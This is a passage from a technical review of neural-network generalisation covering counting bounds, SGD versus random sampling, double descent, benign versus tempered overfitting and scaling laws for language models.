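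The exact condition is N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε, which guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

We can bound p from below for a network with one hidden layer and no biases by fixing the weights of k student units to match the teacher's k units and setting the output weights of the other units to zero. The input weights of those other units can take any value. With d inputs, K student units and Q possible values for each weight, p is at least Q^−(dk + K). For the tiny network above, this gives 1/27, or 3 of the 81 settings. The bound is lower than the true count of 10 because it leaves out some of the copies.

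We can apply the same formula to an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and a single output for odd or even, which has 785,000 three-valued weights. If a teacher with five hidden units could label every digit correctly, copying it into the larger network would fix only 784 × 5 + 1,000 = 4,920 of those weights. With 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the error is then guaranteed to be at most about 9%. With a teacher of 50 units the bound is about 74%, which is worse than guessing, and a bound that counted all 785,000 weights would exceed 1,400%. The theorem is therefore useful only if a very small network can label the data correctly.

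In deeper networks, the weights to each teacher unit from every spare unit in the layer below must also be zero. Far fewer zeros are needed if every unit has its own scaling factor, as in batch normalisation, because setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the size of the teacher plus twice the width of each student layer.

Buzaglo and colleagues also estimated how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to be informative on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 with two-bit weights, the teacher could be at most an eighth as wide, with about 241,000 parameters. For the deeper ResNet-50, it could be at most a twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 parameters. Whether such small teachers exist is unknown, and ordinary training might not find them even if they do.

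The argument depends on many different weight settings producing the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues compare this to a language in which everything after the word "END" has no effect. A random string of fixed length is then more likely to contain a given short description than a given long one, because the short description leaves more of the string free to vary. If each description corresponded to exactly one string, this preference would disappear.

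### From discrete to continuous weights

A random continuous weight has no chance of being exactly zero, so exact copies of this kind take up no volume. Buzaglo and colleagues got round this for networks with one hidden layer by assuming that the training examples lie some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units or its answer change. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result for ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. They build approximate copies of a small network inside a large one:

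- The weights that reproduce the small network can vary within a narrow range around their correct values.
- The spare units have strongly negative biases and only tiny weights from the small network's units, so they are dead.
- The weights leading out of the spare units can take any value, because a dead unit passes nothing on.

Most of the weights in a wide network belong to the last group, so the approximate copies fill a large volume.

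If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we randomly choose a network of width W and depth D that fits n examples, the probability that an output of the chosen network is wrong by more than a set tolerance is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor d appears because a small change in one weight can grow as it passes through later layers, so a deep network that explains the data may tolerate less variation in its weights.

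Take w = 10, d = 3 and D = 10. For comparison, the capacity of the whole class grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, or W²D²:

| Width W of the large network | wdWD | W²D² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 100 million |
| 2,000 | 600,000 | 400 million |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 10 billion |

These figures show how the bounds scale, not how many examples are needed. At a width of 1,000 the new bound is over 300 times smaller, but it still doubles whenever the width doubles. So it explains why a much larger network might need only moderately more data, but not why a larger network should do better.

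The bound also gets weaker when labels are wrong. If m of the n labels are wrong, the error is at most about W(wD + m)d/n. With the sizes above and W = 1,000, the numerator is 3,000 × (100 + m), so 100 wrong labels double it and 1,000 raise it to 3.3 million. To prove this, Madhow and Wang extend the small network with a part that adds a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled point. The large network needs enough spare width to contain this extra part.

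When a fixed share ε of labels is wrong, the guaranteed error stops falling at roughly Wε. This resembles tempered overfitting, in which noise raises the error without making the network useless. But Wε is large for wide networks. With W = 1,000, it reaches 100% when one label in 1,000 is wrong. The result also requires depth to grow with the number of examples, and it holds only over a limited range of training-set sizes.

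Both theorems depend on a small network being able to fit the data. A small network generally can't fit random labels, so the guarantees are not useful for them, which is consistent with the chance-level test results of Zhang and colleagues.

### Sampling real networks without gradients

Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets, because a random labelling rule would match 32 yes-or-no labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

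Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used guess and check on a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The networks learned to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from 2 to 32 examples. The same network could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, so bad solutions existed. Yet guess and check did about as well as SGD and much better than linear models.

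That comparison holds only between networks with similar training loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its predicted labels, so Chiang and colleagues first normalised the weights of each layer. They then compared SGD with guess and check within narrow bands of loss. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without these bands, because most of the randomly sampled networks had high losses.

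Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the weights for SGD. Drawing them between −1 and 1 makes the network's outputs very large, so once it fits the training images, its loss and gradients are tiny and SGD almost stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because it doesn't change which class has the larger output.

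Peleg and Hein trained LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, without weight decay, and kept only those that fitted all 16. They tested them on 2,008 images:

| How the network got its weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |
| SGD from networks that guess and check had found | 95% |

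Guessing would score about 50%, so a typical fitting network gets most of the way from chance to SGD's accuracy without any gradients. But SGD cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. In the last row, SGD started from networks that already fitted the training images and averaged 82.5% accuracy, and it improved nearly all of them. SGD's advantage also remained at similar loss. After a single epoch from good starting weights, its losses were close to those of guess and check, but its test accuracy was still higher.

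### Width helps SGD, and depth affects both

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of LeNet, from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, while the accuracy of randomly sampled networks hardly changed, apart from a small gain at the narrowest widths on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fitted the training images also stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern in fully connected networks and small residual networks.

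This suggests two separate reasons why large networks overfit less than expected. A typical network that fits the data does not get worse as it gets wider, and SGD finds better solutions in wider networks. In these experiments, wider networks trained with SGD had larger margins, meaning that an image would have to change more before the network classified it differently.

Chiang and colleagues had reported that randomly sampled networks also improve with width. Their disagreement with Peleg and Hein comes from how the two groups normalised the loss. Wider sampled networks were more accurate when compared at the same value of Chiang and colleagues' normalised loss, but less accurate at the same value of Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

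Adding layers, by contrast, made randomly sampled networks worse, and made networks trained with SGD worse or left them unchanged. Since the trend was similar for both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to very small training sets, and note that deeper networks can do well when there is plenty of data.

Width and depth both affect guess and check differently in matrix factorisation, a simpler model in which a table of numbers is the product of several matrices that act like the layers of a network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check generalises worse in this model as width increases, eventually becoming worse than gradient descent, but generalises better as depth increases. The effect of size on a typical network that fits the data therefore depends on the architecture and the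 task.

### Does SGD behave like random sampling?

Sampling random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data is a form of Bayesian inference. The prior is the probability of each function under random weights, and the posterior is its probability among the networks that fit. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether SGD finds each function with about its posterior probability.

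Their main experiment used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 MNIST training images labelled odd or even. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions. They trained a million networks with SGD, stopping each when it fitted the training images. Guess and check would have been hopeless with 10,000 images, so they instead drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

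The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the results for either method, and the two methods' probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network trained on film reviews also showed strong correlations.

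Mingard and colleagues conclude that these networks generalise mainly because their architecture is biased towards simple functions, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect. A follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), supports this. The optimiser improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. For example, on an ionosphere dataset with only 301 training examples, the Adam optimiser had an average error of 4.59%, against 5.41% for the Bayesian samples.

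Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinite width, so it may not describe practical networks. Mingard and colleagues themselves cite work that found larger differences when sampling finite-width networks. The test set also has only 100 images, so two networks can agree on all of them and still differ on many others. The close match is good evidence that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to produce similar functions on this task, but weaker evidence about how a typical finite network would behave.

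### Why the amount of data may explain the disagreement

Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD with 16 training images, while Mingard and colleagues found none with 10,000. The counting argument predicts a change in this direction. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that, if a suitable teacher exists, the share of fitting networks with an error above any fixed level shrinks exponentially as training examples are added. With enough data, a training method would have to be strongly biased towards networks with high error to find one.

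*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) illustrates the effect on MNIST with training sets of 1%, 10% and 100% of the images. The solutions found with all 60,000 images also fit the smallest set, but training on that set alone never found solutions like them. The paper attributes this to good solutions occupying a small part of the volume when data are scarce and a relatively large part once more examples have ruled out other solutions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also associates overfitted networks with smaller volumes.

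*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also points out that the experiments with seemingly contradictory results used different amounts of data. But they differed in other ways too, including architecture and how they estimated volume, so the amount of data may not be the whole explanation.

### The case that the optimiser matters

The best evidence for the optimiser's role comes from comparisons that keep the network and the data fixed. In networks that already fitted Peleg and Hein's 16 images, SGD raised accuracy from 82.5% to 95%, and the architecture alone cannot explain that gain. Caruana and colleagues likewise found that conjugate gradient overfitted data that ordinary gradient descent fitted smoothly. Guess and check also lacks stochastic collapse, in which noisy updates pull units towards zero.

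For simple models, researchers can work out mathematically which solution training leads to. If a straight line can separate two classes of points, many other lines usually can too. Gradient descent on the standard classification loss gradually approaches the line with the largest margin, whereas guess and check might return any line that separates the classes.

Still, changing the optimiser rarely makes a good network useless. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) compares 11 gradient-based methods and two others on the same convolutional network. The results differed, but all 13 methods did far better than a linear model.

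### What the two positions share

Supporters of both explanations accept that a large network can fit the training set and still fail on new data, so fitting alone cannot explain good test results. They also agree that the data must have some structure for a network to find. In the counting theorems, this structure takes the form of a small network that reproduces the labels.

Both explanations involve the architecture, since SGD starts from random weights in a particular network and can only reach functions that the network can express. Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimiser changes the results somewhat, and Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They disagree about how much each contributes, which probably depends on the task, the network and the amount of data.

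## Does a larger network overfit in the same way as a smaller one?

Larger and smaller networks overfit differently. A network much too small to fit all its training data leaves many wrong labels unfitted and errs mainly by missing real patterns. One that is only just large enough fits the wrong labels by distorting its whole function, so its test error is often higher than that of a smaller or larger network. A much larger network also memorises the wrong labels, but they affect its outputs on other inputs less. Its test error is usually lower than that of one that is only just large enough, though still higher than it would be with correct labels.

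The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network trained in a given way first fits every training example, including the noise. Test error rises around this size and then falls again, a pattern that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations back to work by Manfred Opper in 1995.

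### The same peak in a linear model

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, shows the same peak, and we can calculate what causes it. Suppose we have n = 100 examples. Each has p features, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and a label equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1. The model has one parameter per feature, and we choose the parameters that minimise the squared error on the examples. If p is above 100, infinitely many choices fit the examples exactly, so we take the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the same solution.

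Noise in the labels adds this much to the squared error on new inputs:

- **Fewer parameters than examples:** p/(n − p − 1)
- **More parameters than examples:** n/(p − n − 1)

Both formulas follow from the fact that if we add up the squares of k independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the reciprocal of the sum averages 1/(k − 2).

1. With fewer parameters than examples, least squares estimates each weight from the part of its feature that the other p − 1 features can't reproduce. This part has n − p + 1 independent components.
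2. The variance of the weight is the noise variance divided by the squared length of that part, which averages 1/(n − p − 1). The features are independent and have variance 1, so the p weights contribute p/(n − p − 1) to the error.
3. With more parameters than examples, features and examples swap roles. To fit the noise in one label without disturbing the others, the weights must move along the part of that example's input that the other n − 1 inputs can't reproduce.
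4. That part has p − n + 1 components, so each of the n labels contributes 1/(p − n − 1).

The last two columns below, from the same calculation, show how far the model's predictions move on average when we raise one training label by 1. For new inputs, this average is a root mean square.

| Parameters | Noise part of the error | Change at that training example | Change at a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
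| 10 | 10/89 = 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 50/49 = 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 95 | 95/4 = 24 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 110 | 100/9 = 11 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 = 0.11 | 1 | 0.03 |

Near 100 parameters, only a tiny part of each input is unique to that example. Fitting a label with so small a part takes very large weights, which affect predictions everywhere. The average error is infinite from 99 to 101 parameters. With 1,000 parameters, the unique part has 901 components, so a small change in the weights is enough to fit the label.

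Noise therefore harms the models with 10 and 1,000 parameters equally, but for different reasons. An error in a label has little effect on the small model's predictions, while the large model reproduces the error in full and hardly changes its other predictions.

These figures leave out the bias. With 1,000 parameters, 100 examples constrain the weights in only 100 of 1,000 directions. The minimum-norm solution leaves the weights at zero in the other 900, so on average it misses 90% of the signal. A larger linear model does better overall only if its extra features make the target easier to express.

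Belkin and colleagues argued that this often happens with real data, because a larger set of features allows smoother functions that fit the examples. They fitted curves through ten points using random ReLU units with trained output weights. The size of the weight vector, scaled for the number of units, fell from about 695 with 40 units to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve was visibly smoother.

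The formulas also show that more data can increase the error. With the model fixed at 100 parameters, raising the number of examples from 50 to 95 increases the noise part of the error from 1.0 to 24, because the model moves closer to its threshold.

### The peak in neural networks

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, without adding label noise. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), which is the number of images times the number of classes. This makes sense because the networks had to match ten output values per image.

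In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in residual networks, five-layer convolutional networks and transformers. They varied the width and trained for a fixed, large number of steps, up to 4,000 epochs. To add label noise, they gave a chosen share of the training images random wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout training.

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) used a teacher network with 30 hidden units to generate 300 examples, with noise as strong as the signal. They trained only the output weights of student networks that had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units.

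| Study | Network and task | Label noise | Test error around the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belkin and colleagues | One hidden layer, MNIST | None added | Peak |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None added | Plateau |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5–20% | Peak |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0–20% | Peak |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Transformers, translation | None added | Peak |
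| Advani and colleagues | One hidden layer, teacher's outputs | As strong as the signal | Peak |

Wrong labels make the peak higher, but it can appear without them. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that any part of the target that the network can't easily express acts like noise, which would explain why the harder CIFAR-100 task produced a peak even with its original labels. MNIST and CIFAR also contain some labelling errors.

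The position of the peak depends on more than the number of parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to the number of training examples. Wrong labels, altered copies of the images and extra examples all make fitting harder, and each moved the peak to wider networks.

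Longer training makes fitting easier, so a large network can cross the threshold during a single run. In such a run, test error falls, rises and falls again. In networks that could only just fit the data, test error did not fall a second time, and stopping training early gave better results. For transformers of some sizes, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made translation worse, as expected from the linear example.

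Advani and colleagues measured overtraining, the amount by which test error rises when training continues past the point of lowest error. Overtraining was greatest when the number of trainable weights was close to the number of examples, and much larger students overtrained less. However, with labels this noisy, the best student after very long training had only about 60 hidden units, so the second descent did not bring the error below its earlier minimum.

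### What early stopping and weight decay do to the peak

In the linear model, noise does the most harm in directions where the training inputs barely vary. Advani and colleagues showed that fitting the noise in a direction eventually adds σ²/λ to the error, where σ² is the noise variance and λ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Gradient descent also learns these low-variation directions most slowly, so stopping early leaves them mostly unfitted and has little effect on the fit in other directions.

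Weight decay has a similar effect because it prevents very large weights. The best strength for it in this model is the noise variance divided by the signal variance, with suitable scaling. We can apply Advani and colleagues' formula for large models to the earlier example, assuming a signal variance of 5. The error here includes bias but not the noise in the new labels themselves:

| Parameters | No weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
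|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 95 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Tuning removes the peak but barely changes the error at 1,000 parameters, where nearly all of it is bias. The error still grows with size because this example spreads a fixed amount of signal over more and more weights, whereas widening a network leaves the task unchanged.

Early stopping came within 3% of the test error of tuned weight decay if the weights started close to zero. It does worse with large starting weights, because training has to stop before their influence disappears. In an over-parameterised model, some of that influence never disappears, because the training examples provide no information about some directions in weight space, so training never moves the weights in those directions.

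Early stopping also reversed the ranking of Advani and colleagues' student networks, so that the largest performed best. It had 54 times as many hidden units as there were examples.

Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak. The exception was residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Weight decay has to be strong enough to remove the peak. Their convolutional networks still showed one when trained with some weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels.

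*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that regularisation of this kind may explain why double descent generally does not appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes. Another likely reason is that these models often train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they never come close to fitting it exactly. They can still overfit when training repeats the same text many times.

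### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A network past the peak may do better than one at the peak and still suffer from the noise it has fitted. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit:

| Type | Test error with unlimited data | Example of a method that fits every point |
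|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible error | Averaging all labels, with weights that become infinite at each training point |
| Tempered | Settles above the lowest possible error, but better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing in classification, or unlimited in regression | A polynomial with as many coefficients as points |

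If 10% of the training labels are wrong in a task with two classes that don't overlap, a model that copies the label of the nearest training example will be wrong on about 10% of new inputs. More data brings the nearest example closer, but its label still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the overfitting is tempered.

The weighted average is benign because other examples outweigh a wrong label everywhere except very close to it. This leaves a spike at each wrong label, and the spikes take up less and less space as data accumulate. The polynomial is catastrophic because it swings widely between the points it has to pass through.

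Mallinar and colleagues found that deep networks trained until they fit every training label are tempered. They trained a wide residual network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with different shares of labels flipped. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not bring it back to the level reached with clean labels. On a two-class version of MNIST, a fully connected network was benign when trained for one epoch but tempered when trained to fit every label.

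These experiments can only estimate what would happen with unlimited data. Many proofs of benign overfitting apply when the number of input dimensions is large compared with the number of examples. In a real task, the number of dimensions stays fixed as we collect more data, which helps explain why the networks' overfitting is tempered despite these proofs.

### How a network can fit a wrong label locally

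A large network can use spare units to change its output in one small region. With a single input x, three ReLU units are enough to make a spike of height 1 at a point c:

spike(x) = [ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]/w

The spike is zero for every x more than w away from c. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and w is 0.001, adding the spike corrects the output at c and changes it for only 0.2% of inputs. To make the same correction, a network without spare units would have to adjust units that already shape the function elsewhere. Adding a spike like this is how a network can overfit in one region while fitting another well, as Caruana and colleagues observed.

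Training may not produce spikes this narrow. The function might instead run in straight lines from each training point to the next, which Mallinar and colleagues list as another tempered method. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, one wrong label would then affect only the two gaps beside it, again about 0.2% of the inputs.

But if 10% of the labels are wrong, a gap between neighbouring training points is unaffected only when the labels at both ends are right. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so wrong labels affect 19% of the inputs. With a million points the share is still 19%, because the gaps shrink as fast as the number of wrong labels grows. Local errors can therefore add up to a lasting rise in test error. For overfitting to be benign, the affected regions would have to shrink faster than the gaps.

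In real networks, which have many inputs, SGD determines the fit instead of someone placing the spikes by hand. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for how it does this. At the threshold, effectively only one function fits the training data, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins its overall shape. In a larger network, many functions fit the data, and SGD can find one that fits the noise and still works well on new data.

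### Where large networks store wrong labels

Studies from 2025 and 2026 examined the internal workings of networks that had fitted wrong labels. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. To compare two networks, they found each test image's nearest neighbour based on one network's hidden activity, then checked how near it was based on the other's. Their measure is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours in one network are also near in the other, and about 1 if the two networks' arrangements of the images are unrelated.

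In very wide networks, moderate label noise hardly changed how the last hidden layer arranged the test images. The damage appeared in the next step, where the network turns that layer's activity into a score for each class. These scores differed even between two wide networks trained on the same noisy labels from different random starts.

Near the threshold, networks trained from different initialisations also differed in their hidden layers, and this difference rose and fell with width much as test error did. Networks well below the threshold were not harmed in the same way, and a little label noise even made their hidden layers slightly more informative.

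Umar and colleagues suggest that wide networks may be robust partly because very wide hidden layers come to resemble layers of random, untrained units, as in lazy training. This robustness has a limit. When every label was random, the hidden layers were less useful for the real task than untrained layers with random weights.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. All three networks eventually fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well. The largest network's test loss rose while it learned the wrong labels, then began to fall after about 7,000 epochs.

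Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average activity for correctly labelled images of frogs with that for images of frogs labelled as something else, and did the same for every other class. The two patterns grew less alike during training, especially in later layers. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity like that of the correctly labelled images. The network seemed to process the mislabelled images separately, which would limit their effect on how it classifies new images.

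This is compatible with the results of Umar and colleagues, because a network can treat memorised training images as special cases without changing how it represents new images. But separation is not enough to produce a second descent. The network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well as the largest one, yet its test loss did not fall again. The networks differed in both depth and width, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of width alone.

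### A rule and its exceptions in the same units

Real images make it hard to tell what rule a network has learned. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) avoided this problem by using modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Past the threshold width, widening a network improved test accuracy or left it unchanged. Stronger weight decay raised this threshold.

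When a network has learned this rule, its weights rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit's weights. Test accuracy became nearly perfect, even for networks trained with 80% wrong labels. The parts they removed still fitted many of the wrong labels but were little use for new pairs. The networks had learned the rule, but the wrong labels they had memorised hid it in their outputs.

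Liu and Lu then tried to separate the rule from the exceptions by keeping some hidden units and deleting others, but this helped much less. Many units evidently contributed to both, so a large network does not simply memorise with one set of units and generalise with another. A wrong label can change the outputs only for nearby inputs even though the weights that store it are spread across the layer. The successful method also required knowing in advance that the rule produces waves, which we wouldn't know for most tasks.

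At the start of training, Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones, while Kubo and colleagues saw the opposite order. The training methods may explain the difference, since Liu and Lu used all the examples in every update (full batches) and Kubo and colleagues used batches of 512. Liu and Lu also saw wrong labels fitted first on MNIST when they used full batches. The order matters for early stopping, which works best if a network learns the real patterns before the exceptions.

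### One network or the average of many

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, explain the peak using the theory of how to compress data from an unknown source. Compression and prediction are closely related, because a good predictor gives high probability to what actually happens and can therefore encode it briefly. Their upper limit on a network's excess test loss has four parts:

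- **Mismatch:** the cost of a true source that the networks can't express exactly.
- **Ignorance:** the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right parameters in advance.
- **Prior:** the extra cost of starting from imperfect assumptions about those parameters.
- **Commitment:** the cost of relying on one best-fitting network instead of averaging over all plausible ones.

The cost of ignorance never falls as the networks get larger, so it can't produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the cost of commitment causes most of the peak. They tested this with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using completely random labels to remove the mismatch. With random labels, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303.

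Close to the threshold, single networks trained with SGD had an average test loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of about 0.02% every time. Averaging the probabilities from eight long runs of a noisier training method, which approximates an average over all plausible networks, gave a loss of 2.303. The individual SGD networks gave very high probabilities to arbitrary guesses, and averaging evened these out.

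With 20% wrong labels, the average showed no pronounced peak either. Averaging ordinary SGD networks also helped, but it took many of them. With 20% wrong labels, averaging 32 or more removed the rise in test error. With fully random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak but did not remove it.

This fits Neal and colleagues' earlier finding that the variance from random starting weights falls once networks are over-parameterised. It also fits the disagreement between hidden layers that Umar and colleagues found near the threshold. In both the linear and the deep case, the peak comes largely from details that the data don't determine well.

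The explanation is still incomplete. Cheng and Spiegel derived an upper limit rather than an exact formula, and did not measure every part of it. Their random-label experiment shows that commitment can greatly increase error near the threshold, but not that it is the main cause of the peak in every setting.

### Is the peak an artefact of counting parameters?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that some double descent curves are two ordinary curves joined together. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent in decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves. They added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the data. A single tree can't usefully grow beyond that point, so they then added more trees and averaged their predictions.

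Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves lowered the error at first and sometimes raised it later, while adding trees only lowered it. The peak in Belkin and colleagues' error curve appeared exactly where they had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it. Boosting, which adds trees in sequence to correct earlier mistakes, gave the same result.

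In least squares, the change is less obvious. Up to n parameters, where n is the number of training examples, each new feature gives the model another direction to fit. Beyond n, the minimum-norm solution still fits only n directions, and extra features improve the choice of those directions. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against a measure of how many parameters the model effectively uses on new inputs, instead of the total parameter count, the curves returned to a traditional U shape.

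They limit their claim to methods other than deep learning, and part of it doesn't carry over to neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues made networks wider without switching to another way of adding parameters, and the peak still appeared. Belkin and colleagues changed how they initialised their networks at the threshold. Below it, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and above it they used random weights. When they used random weights throughout, the results were noisier but the peak remained.

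Parameter count can also be a poor measure of complexity in deep networks, since having more parameters does not necessarily mean learning a more complicated function. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible.

A better measure of complexity would change how we explain the peak in test error, but not whether it occurs. If we widen a network step by step and train each version until it fits noisy data, test error may still rise before it falls.

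### An exception in image generation

Large networks can also overfit in a way that gets worse with size. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They train on real images with noise added and learn to predict the noise, which is a regression task much like the ones above.

In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 small photographs of faces. They paired each photograph with m fixed noise samples. In their simplified theory, test loss starts to rise when model size is comparable to the number of photographs, n, but peaks only at a size of about n × m. It then falls again, but not to its earlier minimum.

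In practice m is about 2,000, because training adds fresh noise each time it reuses an image. This puts the peak so far away that real models are on the rising part of the curve before it. A larger model averages out the added noise, as in ordinary regression. But the best way to remove noise from a fixed set of photographs is to reproduce those photographs, so the model moves closer to memorising its training set. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting.

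Regularisation changed the result here too. With early stopping, both the peak and the high plateau disappeared, and large models did better than unregularised models of any size.

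## When does network size change the results?

A larger network does better when size limits the smaller one's performance, as is usual for language models trained on fresh text. It can do worse when trained on many repeats of a small dataset with weak regularisation. A larger network may also improve on average while doing worse on rare kinds of example, and it memorises more of its training text.

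### Why language models keep improving with size

On MNIST, widening a network beyond a modest size hardly changes its accuracy, whereas language models have improved steadily over many doublings. Researchers usually judge language models by their loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

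L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the last term is the extra loss from having too little data.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted this formula to 60 models that made a single pass over their data. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters and saw between 50 million and 6 billion tokens of web text. The fit gave E = 1.838, A = 216.6, α = 0.300, B = 4,964 and β = 0.427. Doubling the parameters therefore removes 19% of the middle term, since 2^−0.300 is 0.81, and doubling the data removes 26% of the last term. With 800 million tokens, the formula gives:

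| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited data | Gain from doubling the parameters | Gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 32 | 1.31 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 250 million | 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The 25-million-parameter model is small for its data, so increasing its size helps more than adding text. The 250-million-parameter model is large for its data and gains more from extra text, but doubling its size still lowers the loss by 0.12, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%.

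Network size therefore affects both language models and digit classifiers, but to different degrees. Language contains so many patterns that even large models are limited by their capacity, and the size term is still substantial. A network of modest width has already learned most of the patterns in MNIST. Developers also tend to add data as they add parameters, which lowers both terms.

The gains from increasing network size do shrink as networks grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the constants from the original Chinchilla fit to more than 400 models: A = 406.4 and α = 0.34 for model size, and B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 for data. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By these constants, doubling its size would have lowered its loss by only about 0.018, and doubling its data by about 0.029.

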